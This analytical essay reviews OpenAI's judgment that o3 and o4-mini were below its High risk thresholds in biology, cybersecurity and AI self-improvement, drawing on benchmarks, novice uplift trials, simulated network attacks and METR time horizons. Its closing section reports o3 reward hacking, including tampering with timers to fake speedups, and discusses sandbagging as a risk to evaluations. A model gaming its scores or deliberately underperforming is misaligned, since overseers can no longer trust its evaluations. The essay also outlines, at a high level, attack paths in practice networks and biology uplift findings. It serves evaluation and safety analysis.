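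OpenAI's 350 questions came from the same organisation as the Virology Capabilities Test, tested the same skill and probably overlap with it, but the scores need to be compared carefully because the formats differ. In OpenAI's single-select version, the model picks the one right answer. In the Virology Capabilities Test as SecureBio scored it, each question has four to ten statements, and the model has to identify all the true ones and none of the false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes this format and says the experts worked under the same rule. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except a language model or a colleague.

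The all-or-nothing rule pushes scores down and stretches the gaps between them. Suppose that a question has n statements and that somebody judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of full marks is then

qⁿ.

When all five statements must be right, a person who gets 74% of individual statements right scores about 22%, and a model that gets 85% right scores about 44%. These scores are close to the experts' and o3's results, and they show how an 11-point advantage on each statement doubles the overall score. Random guessing scores 20% when one of five options is right, but only about 3% when someone has to sort five statements correctly. The experts' 22% therefore doesn't show that they were worse than the people who averaged 40% on OpenAI's version.

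Images do not explain the low human score either, since the experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). More likely, the score is low because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and practitioners often disagree. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contains the views of the whole field, so asking one is like polling many specialists. SecureBio also found a few cases in which several AI models consistently answered differently from the key.

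OpenAI already had SecureBio's questions, so the SAG knew before the launch that o3 did better on them than the average person. The new benchmark publicly showed how far o3 outperformed specialists. Its creators drew a stronger policy conclusion than OpenAI did. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that they considered expert-level help with highly dual-use methods, which can serve both medicine and weapons, to be a dual-use technology itself. They wanted AI developers to keep such help out of publicly available systems and offer it only to verified researchers at suitable institutions. xAI added safeguards to its models as a result.

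This is consistent with the verdict, because OpenAI's threshold concerns what novices can do with a model, while the benchmark focuses on expertise itself. SecureBio points out that its test covers standard methods that researchers use every day and does not measure how hazardous a model is. It also addresses the objection that only someone with experience could ask such detailed questions. It argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the benchmark covers the problems on which people then most need an expert.

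### Why written tests cannot settle the question

An expert who writes a question has already decided what matters, described it in the right terms and often supplied a photograph. A beginner in the lab may not notice a problem, may describe it badly and may not recognise a false answer. The beginner must also do things that a text can only describe, such as keeping cells free of contamination, handling small volumes accurately and judging by eye whether a culture is healthy. A procedure has many steps, and a failure at one can ruin the rest.

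OpenAI's four written tests could overstate what a novice would achieve, but they could also understate it. A model usually gets one attempt at a test question, whereas a determined person can spend weeks with several models, asking follow-up questions and comparing their answers.

Knowledge benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the 2026 OpenAI model outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had. Once models outscore all the experts, further gains on such tests reveal little about what happens in a laboratory.

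### What studies with novices found

The alternative is an uplift study, which compares people given access to AI with people given only the ordinary internet. This design comes close to OpenAI's definition of High, because the internet without AI is a reasonable proxy for the tools available in 2021. Several such studies have appeared since OpenAI's determination, and two gave participants o3 and o4-mini along with other models.

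Zhang and colleagues studied written and computer-based tasks. Ten novices without science backgrounds, whose degrees were in subjects such as English, film and sociology, worked through questions from six benchmarks, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer programming tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI scored 22.2%.

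With AI, the novices' accuracy across all the tasks rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Their odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose by a factor of 4.16. This is a large effect, and it shows how misleading an expert baseline can be, because a model well short of expert level would still be a big improvement on 5%.

The novices often did worse than a model working alone, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Almost 90% of those with AI reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards. The study is limited because only ten people answered the written questions and everyone knew whether they had AI. AI also didn't help on one long virology task, but the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so the hardest part of the search was already done.

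The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied a task closer to laboratory work by asking non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, puts the odds of writing a feasible protocol 4.7 times higher for people with AI than for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success almost five times more likely, which again confuses odds with probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

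The institute tested some protocols in a real laboratory to check its scoring. According to Transformer, the institute also reported from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This finding does not show how many would have succeeded without that help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) addressed that question directly in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five were studying science or engineering, so they fit OpenAI's "basic technical background" well. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers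 that can block dangerous topics switched off.

The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants got objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

AI made no measurable difference to the main result, the share of people who completed the three core tasks, which was 5.2% with AI (four of 77) and 6.6% without it (five of 76). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the evidence and estimated that AI made success at a typical task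 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants' chat logs help explain the gap between this result and the benchmarks. The models gave good step-by-step guidance for growing cells but often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials for the cloning task. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

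The trial is the best evidence available on the April verdict, and it offers some support. It tested the released models with people of roughly the right background, and it makes a very large effect on novices unlikely but cannot exclude a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case, because people will get better at using models and other developers will build tools around them.

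The framework sets no minimum number of novices, so it is unclear whether the likely effect would count as High. The pooled estimate for the three core tasks is a 1.32-fold improvement. Applied to the control group's 6.6% success rate, that would mean 87 successes among a thousand novices (plausible range about 45 to 155) instead of 66.

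## Why were the models judged below High in cybersecurity?

OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High for two reasons. Neither model solved enough professional-level Capture the Flag (CTF) challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden secret to find, and neither could complete an attack on a realistic practice network unless OpenAI supplied part of the code. In the system card, OpenAI concluded that the models did not pose a high risk of autonomous cyber operations, although both were better at them than any model it had released before.

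### Capture the Flag challenges

In a CTF challenge, the player breaks into a program or computer, or cracks a cipher, to retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves the player succeeded. Students and professionals compete in these challenges. The challenges suit automated testing because a program can check whether the model found the flag.

OpenAI tested the models on more than 100 publicly available challenges covering attacks on websites, taking programs apart to find weaknesses, exploiting programs while they run, cryptography and a few miscellaneous skills. One of its cybersecurity experts sorted them by the level of knowledge needed, as high-school, collegiate or professional. Every collegiate and professional challenge, and most of the high-school ones, required at least two linked steps that a player could not copy from a textbook. The model worked on a Linux computer with common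 hacking tools installed and could run commands much as a person would. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the share of challenges solved at least once in 12 attempts.

| Level of challenge | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 89% | 80% |
| Collegiate | 68% | 55% |
| Professional | 59% | 41% |

Both models did much better than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which the company attributed to better use of tools and long runs. It still considered their scores on the professional-level challenges too low for High, but it did not publish the score High would require.

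Pass@12 gives full credit for a puzzle if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so the 59% score on professional-level puzzles can include ones the model usually fails. Failed attempts carry no penalty in the puzzles, but in a real attack each one may alert the people defending the network.

The choice of challenges probably raised the scores too. OpenAI turned off web browsing, but solutions to public challenges may still have been in the training data. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, OpenAI reported that it had added newer challenges and removed those that were trivial or did not test meaningful skills. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the revised set. If that is a relative fall, o3's 59% would become roughly 30–41%.

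Despite its lower scores, o3 still had the best result on professional challenges among the four models OpenAI compared when it tested GPT-5 in August 2025. Models then improved quickly, with scores on CTF challenges rising from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*.

### The practice networks

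In a CTF challenge, the player knows that there is a flaw and roughly where to look, but someone attacking a company has to work out which machines exist, which of them matter and in what order to attack them. For the April launch, OpenAI tested this with a new evaluation called Cyber Range, in which a model attacks a simulated network from start to finish.

OpenAI built two scenarios, one of which imitates the network of a small online retailer. The network has two ordinary computers, a server for building software, a web server running a real open-source shop program, and cloud storage that holds sensitive data. The model, acting as the attacker, starts with access to one computer and has to reach the cloud storage. To do so, it has to find a badly protected server, take an administrator's password from it, use a known weakness to run code on the web server, and collect the credentials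 for the storage. The task is difficult because, although each step is familiar, the model does not know in advance where the weaknesses are or how they fit together.

The other scenario has only two computers. The attacker finds a password, uses it to move to the second computer and exploits a flaw there to gain full control. OpenAI deliberately made this scenario easier and acknowledged that it was unrealistic. OpenAI expected a model that failed this scenario to fail the retailer one too.

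OpenAI ran both scenarios with three levels of help:

| Help given | Online retailer, 30 attempts | Two computers, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided: the goal and a login key | Neither model succeeded | Neither model succeeded |
| Hints: a rough plan of the attack as well | Neither model succeeded | Neither model succeeded |
| Solver code: part of the code for a solution | Both succeeded fairly reliably | Both succeeded reliably |

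The helpful-only versions that OpenAI tested also failed at the retailer, so refusals do not explain the failures. Web browsing did not help either.

When given solver code, o3 and o4-mini did better than earlier models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini struggled with the retailer even with the code, which they did not always read properly. o3 and o4-mini stayed focused on the goal and could run complicated commands through the connection into the network. They could carry out most of an attack once someone had solved the hardest part for them, but they couldn't solve it themselves.

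### What can 30 failures show?

A model that fails 30 times in a row may still succeed occasionally. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how often, so the following calculation is the author's own. It assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model's chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of failing all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

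So at 95% confidence, 30 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 9.5% per attempt. Over 12 attempts, the number in OpenAI's main measure, a model with that rate would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.095)¹² ≈ 70%.

The trials alone cannot rule out a model that would probably rob the retailer if an attacker let it try a dozen times. The two-computer scenario had only 16 attempts, so the upper limits on its success rate are even higher, at about 17% per attempt and 89% over 12 attempts.

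These are upper limits, and other results make rates near them unlikely for the retailer. Both models also failed all 30 attempts with hints, which gave them a rough plan. Such a plan should not make a model worse, so its success rate without hints should be no higher than its rate with them. Combining the two sets of failures gives 60, which lowers the limit to about 4.9% per attempt, or 45% over 12 attempts.

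OpenAI's milestone analysis, which measured how far the models got even when the attack failed, is further evidence. In July, when OpenAI compared the models with ChatGPT agent, it reported that they found the software server and the web server unaided but rarely got further. They occasionally obtained the administrator's username and password but could not use them. With hints, they reliably found both the login page and the password, but not a way to run their own code on the web server. A model that completed the whole attack in nearly one attempt out of ten would probably get much further than this in several others, for instance by taking over the web server but failing to find the data.

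OpenAI called the milestones a rough measure because they left out some necessary steps that were hard to detect automatically. Even so, the milestones make a 9.5% success rate at the retailer hard to believe.

The results are less reassuring for the two-computer scenario. Without any help, o4-mini reached every milestone that OpenAI recorded and failed only to carry out the final exploit correctly. It might well have succeeded with more attempts.

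ChatGPT agent failed all 16 of its unaided attempts at the two-computer scenario in July 2025. When OpenAI ran the scenario 30 times for the GPT-5 system card in August, ChatGPT agent solved it once, and o3 performed much as it had in April. OpenAI attributed the change in ChatGPT agent's result to the larger number of trials. A model with a success rate of one in 30 would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time.

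A single success would probably not have changed the April verdict. In the same August tests, a small version of GPT-5 solved the two-computer scenario twice without help and became the first model to solve the retailer scenario with hints. OpenAI still placed it below High, reasoning that the two-computer scenario needs little depth of skill and that the model needed considerable help with the others. The retailer scenario therefore matters much more to the verdict on o3 and o4-mini than the two-computer scenario does.

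In the August results, the small version of GPT-5 did better than the full one, and OpenAI thought this was likely because it typically worked for longer. Some of the April failures may likewise reflect how long the models worked, as well as what they were able to do.

### Pattern Labs' tests

OpenAI also had an outside assessment from Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular. Irregular writes most of its challenges itself instead of taking them from public competitions, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers. This makes them a useful check on OpenAI's own challenges. As in a CTF, the model has to retrieve a hidden flag, within a limited number of interactions.

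According to Irregular, people with limited experience in cybersecurity should be able to solve its easy challenges. Medium challenges take several steps, such as combining flaws. Hard ones require different kinds of insight and can be difficult even for experienced practitioners. An expert level is meant to challenge the best in the profession, but OpenAI reported no results at that level for o3 or o4-mini.

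| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved by o3 | Solved by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Medium | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Hard | 4 | 0 | 0 |

o3 and o4-mini each solved 23 of the 36 challenges. Although o4-mini had lower CTF scores, it did better than o3 on the medium challenges, so it was not weaker at hacking in every respect.

Pattern Labs also measured average success rates for three kinds of skill. Both models succeeded 51% of the time at evasion (avoiding detection by security systems). In simulated attacks on networks, o3 succeeded 29% of the time and o4-mini 25%. In finding and exploiting software flaws, o3 succeeded 29% of the time and o4-mini 34%. The network result is consistent with the models' failures in OpenAI's own simulated networks, where they had trouble putting a series of steps together.

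Irregular reported that when the models had a target's source code, they sometimes compiled it and built their own copy to practise on, as a capable human attacker might. At other times they found a key piece of information that would have given them further access and then ignored it. The system card adds that a model could mistake a small setback for a serious failure and abandon its whole strategy.

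Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular wrote in its own account that neither model posed "a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool". Both conclusions rest partly on the models' failure to solve any of the hard challenges, of which there were only four. By the same reasoning as for the 30 failures, a model that could solve about half of all such challenges would still have roughly a 5% chance of failing four chosen at random. The description of how the models lost track of their own progress is therefore valuable, because it gives a reason for the failures that does not depend on sample size.

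Later tests of GPT-5 strengthen the conclusion about o3. Pattern Labs tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and found it better than o3, with success in 49% of the simulated network attacks and in several challenges that o3 had failed. In one of these challenges, GPT-5 had to read log files on a shared storage server, work out how a client computer proved its identity, and impersonate the server that the client trusted. GPT-5 still solved none of the four hard challenges, and Pattern Labs again expected it to be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The OpenAI card states that GPT-5 does not automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or enable the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. If that is right, it is very likely true of o3 as well.

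### Automation or assistance?

That statement about GPT-5 covers the two kinds of automation that OpenAI names in the framework's definition of High.

The evidence is strongest on whole operations. The models could not defeat the simulated retailer even with a plan, although it was an easier target than the threshold describes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, explains how its practice networks were easier than real ones. They still lacked the defences and monitoring that could interrupt an attack on a hardened target. They also contained fewer distracting details than a network that people have used for years, which made the right path easier to find. The models' failure against the retailer is therefore good evidence that they were below High, provided that OpenAI drew out most of what they could do,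 although success would not have shown that they were High.

OpenAI used the same logic in 2026, when it treated strong results on all its cybersecurity tests as necessary but not sufficient for High and said that earlier models had each fallen short on at least one. By that logic, the failures in Cyber Range were enough to keep o3 and o4-mini below High, regardless of what CTF score OpenAI had in mind.

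The tests provide less evidence about whether the models can discover flaws. The CTF challenges contain flaws planted by their designers, and the attack on the retailer used a publicly known weakness. Neither test required a model to find an unknown flaw in software that people use.

Five weeks after the launch, the security researcher Heelan (2025) reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that o3 had helped him find a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's developers did not yet know about it, and it was remote, meaning that an attacker could reach it from another machine. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on a large share of the world's servers, so such a flaw could be useful to an attacker. Heelan used only o3's ordinary API, without tools or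 any software to guide the model through the task.

Heelan's result shows that o3 could contribute to real vulnerability research in a way that OpenAI's published tests did not measure, and with a simpler set-up than OpenAI had used. The verdict may still have been right. Heelan, an expert, was already auditing that code for flaws when he turned to o3, so he had chosen a promising place to look. The threshold also requires a model to automate exploitation, and finding a flaw is only part of that work.

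How much this matters depends on whether assistance can count towards High, which the April wording does not make clear. OpenAI's later description of High seems broader. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that it covers models that could "assist" with tasks ranging from complex intrusions to developing zero-day exploits.

If helping a human hacker counts toward High, the April tests are weaker evidence for the verdict, because the model worked alone in all of them. OpenAI reported no experiment that compared hackers with and without o3. Pattern Labs inferred its conclusion about moderately skilled attackers from what the models did alone, and did not address how much the models would help an expert like Heelan.

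The trials with solver code come closest to testing assistance, since they show what the models could do when given a skilled person's work. But they are hard to interpret. Someone who can write the code for the hardest part of an attack may not need much help with the rest, and OpenAI dropped this condition in August because it made the task too easy. However, an attacker with many similar targets needs to write the code only once, and a model that can adapt it and carry out each attack saves the attacker labour on every target. The April trials did not test this, because the models used the code only on the network OpenAI had written it for.

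## Why were the models judged below High in AI self-improvement?

OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High because they did well at programming tasks that a person had specified in detail, but poorly at longer and more open-ended work. To reach High in this category, a model must help OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the models could competently fix bugs in real software, but that such tasks are "much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant".

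### The five tests

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interview questions | 97 multiple-choice and 18 programming questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers | Near-perfect on programming; similar to o1 on multiple choice |
| SWE-bench Verified | 477 reported problems in public software projects | Helpful-only o3: 71% |
| OpenAI pull requests | Code changes that OpenAI's employees had already made | o3: 44%; o4-mini: 39% |
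| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming and management jobs, worth $453,800 in total | o3 earned $86,100 on the programming jobs |
| PaperBench | Replication of 20 AI research papers | o4-mini: 24%; o1: 23%; o3: 18% |

The interview questions are a weak test of research ability. OpenAI considers the programming part saturated, and every model since o1 has scored about the same on the multiple-choice part. Each question is about an hour's work, while OpenAI estimates that a real research project takes from a month to more than a year.

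In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then edits the code without seeing the tests that will check its work. Averaged over four attempts per problem, o3 and o4-mini both scored higher than every model OpenAI had launched before. Part of their lead over o1 may come from the scaffolding, the software around the model, because OpenAI used different scaffolding for models older than o3-mini.

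The third test comes closest to the job named in the threshold. It uses pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. For each task, OpenAI restored its own code to its state before an employee's change, gave the model a written description of what to do, and let it work with command-line tools. The model succeeded only if it passed all the hidden tests. OpenAI kept the models off the internet to avoid leaking its code.

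OpenAI didn't say whether it considers 44% a poor score, and it gave no score for human engineers. An assistant who could correctly make 44% of a team's code changes from a description might be quite useful, as long as somebody could quickly tell which changes were right. But a person had already decided what to change and written it down, which is a good part of an engineer's work. The older o3-mini did badly on this test, and OpenAI suspected that it had followed instructions poorly and confused the format for using tools, so a low score may reflect problems that have little to do with research engineering.

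SWE-Lancer uses real jobs that clients paid freelancers to do. The model has to fix a bug or build a feature in the programming jobs, and choose the best of several proposed solutions in the management jobs. OpenAI first reported that a model could earn up to $500,800 in total, and that o4-mini earned $56,375 on programming and at most $14,250 on management. In July 2025, OpenAI fixed several problems with the test that had affected the earnings and replaced its results, with the maximum possible earnings falling to $453,800. A helpful-only o3 with web browsing solved 55% of the programming jobs, more than any other model, but earned about $10,000 less than the o3 launch candidate, so it must have missed some of the better-paid ones.

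OpenAI also changed its explanation for o4-mini's trouble with the management jobs. In April, it wrote that the model often misdiagnosed the cause of a fault and so chose the wrong proposal. In July, it wrote that the o4-mini models did not submit their answers in the required format, and that further elicitation might raise their scores. The new explanation suggests a weakness in the testing rather than a missing skill. The SAG had only the April results when it made its finding. The correction probably would not have changed that finding, because every model earned far less than the maximum in both versions.

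PaperBench requires a model to reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, by working out what each paper contributed, writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. The marking schemes contain 8,316 items, about 416 per paper. Models can earn partial credit, so o4-mini's score of 24% does not mean that it replicated five of the papers.

o3 scored five points below o1 on PaperBench, although it was better at programming, and OpenAI did not explain why. Its extra skill may not have carried over to long projects, or OpenAI's set-up may have suited it badly. In the second case, the score would say little about what o3 could do for a researcher who was willing to adjust the set-up.

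OpenAI wrote that the models performed poorly on "more real-world or open-ended tasks" but did not specify which tests it meant. SWE-Lancer and PaperBench are the most likely candidates. Even PaperBench is only partly open-ended, because the idea, experimental design and results come from work that has already been published. None of the five tests required a model to choose a research question.

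### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, tested earlier checkpoints of both models. It measured their time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour. According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, the horizon was about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both were longer than the horizons of other public models and longer than METR had projected from earlier trends. METR counted an attempt as a failure if the model had gamed the scoring. It did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

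Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled people to do most of them against the clock. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took about a minute. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades took eight hours. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results. If h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

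P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was roughly a fifth of the horizon for 50%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. If o3 followed the same pattern, it would have reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 18 minutes, and it would have completed about 19% of tasks that take a person eight hours. With that success rate, it would have needed a lot of supervision to do a research engineer's work.

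The human times also come from people who were new to the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, so a job that takes a newcomer 90 minutes would take a maintainer between 5 and 18 minutes. An assistant that can do such jobs therefore saves its user less time than one would expect from the headline figure. Models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions, than on tidy tasks of the same length.

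However, a time horizon can make a model seem less dependable than it is. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who learned which tasks it always completed could delegate them with confidence.

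Horizons have grown quickly since o3. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released less than a year after o3, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is about eight times o3's 90 minutes, or three doublings. Horizons would have doubled fewer than two times in that period at the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, which was one doubling about every seven months.

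That comparison is rough because METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, whereas the estimates for o3's generation were much less noisy. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

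A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. o3 was already past this easy stretch, so the stretch does not explain the growth in time horizons since April 2025.

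Models have improved less on work that requires judgement. For the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The gap between well-specified and open-ended tasks, which OpenAI relied on for its determination, was therefore still visible 19 months later in models with far longer time horizons.

### Working alone and helping a researcher

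The threshold depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, but OpenAI and METR both measured what models could complete by themselves. A model may save a researcher an afternoon by finding one error even if it cannot finish the task alone, and it may save very little time on tasks it usually completes if the researcher has to read every line it writes.

Programming is also only part of research. Suppose that a model helps with a share c of a researcher's working time and makes that part k times faster. The researcher's overall speed rises by a factor of

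1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c ÷ k).

If programming takes half the working week and a model doubles its speed, research goes about 1.33 times as fast. The model would have to make programming three times as fast to speed up research by 50%, the lower of Mowshowitz's two guesses at what the threshold requires. It would have to reduce programming time to zero to reach 100%, the higher guess. A model could therefore do very well on SWE-bench Verified and remain below High, unless it also helped with choosing, running and interpreting experiments.

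OpenAI could have measured the effect more directly by giving o3 to a random half of its research teams for a couple of months before launch. To match the threshold's wording, it would also have needed a third group of teams with an extra human engineer instead of the model, and all the teams would otherwise have had to use 2024 tools. This would have been slow and expensive, with few teams to compare, and a team's progress over two months is hard to measure. A cheaper design is to decide at random whether a researcher may use AI on each task, then compare how long the tasks take. OpenAI reported no experiment of either kind, and no survey of how much the models helped its own staff.

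One proposal would avoid the problem by making the threshold easier to measure. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's indicators for Critical are not measurable and would come too late. It recommends that a company halt when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. Outsiders could check such a rule, unlike a claim about OpenAI's internal productivity, but it would again depend on what models do alone.

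### Studies of people at work

METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied developers using the AI tools of the time. The tools made the developers 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. This supports OpenAI's verdict. If leading models slowed experienced programmers down, it is unlikely that, at most a few months later, o3 was as useful as a good engineer to every researcher at OpenAI.

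The trial is still indirect evidence, because it covered the tools of early 2025 in general and maintaining open-source software differs from running machine-learning experiments. The gap between METR's contractors and maintainers suggests that people who know their code well probably have the least to gain from an assistant that doesn't know it. A researcher working with unfamiliar code might have gained more from o3.

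In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company estimated AI agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked.

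OpenAI reached the intern goal 17 months after it released o3, so o3 is unlikely to have matched a mid-career engineer. However, "intern" and "mid-career" are loose labels, and the threshold depends on a model's effect on research. Many fast, cheap intern-level AIs working at once might help a researcher as much as one experienced colleague.

None of OpenAI's figures measures that effect directly. In a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI tracked how much its staff used agents, how they spent their time, how many lines of code they changed and how many experiments they ran. A team can double its experiments without learning twice as much, and OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these counts. Its researchers now use agents throughout the day, so there is probably no comparable group working without them.

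In the November data, agents also performed unevenly on real research work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed on its own work. If o3's 90-minute horizon was inflated to a similar degree, o3 was further below High than METR's result suggests.

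The closest thing to an outside measurement of AI's effect on a company's research concerns OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If these estimates are right, AI help alone had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which is within the range Mowshowitz guessed for OpenAI's High threshold.

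The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It also compares two periods, so something besides AI may have changed between them, although METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

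Even this much access did not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning level for automated research. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI published no comparable data on staff productivity for outside reviewers to examine.

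## Did cheating and deception by the models make the test results less reliable?

Cheating and deception probably did not change any of the three verdicts, but OpenAI published too little to rule this out, especially in biology. When the SAG concludes from low scores that a model is below High, it assumes that the model tried and that the scores measure the relevant skill. In tests by outside organisations, both assumptions were sometimes false for o3.

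If testers miss reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, the model looks more capable than it is. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, makes it look less capable. Sandbagging is therefore the greater threat to a finding that a model is below the High threshold, although o3's reward hacking is better documented.

### How o3 gamed its scores

According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts at METR's tasks. The rate varied by task. In one problem from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, the model must speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time.

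METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), published seven weeks after the launch, gave more detail. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. It hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. Harder tasks or different scaffolding may also have contributed.

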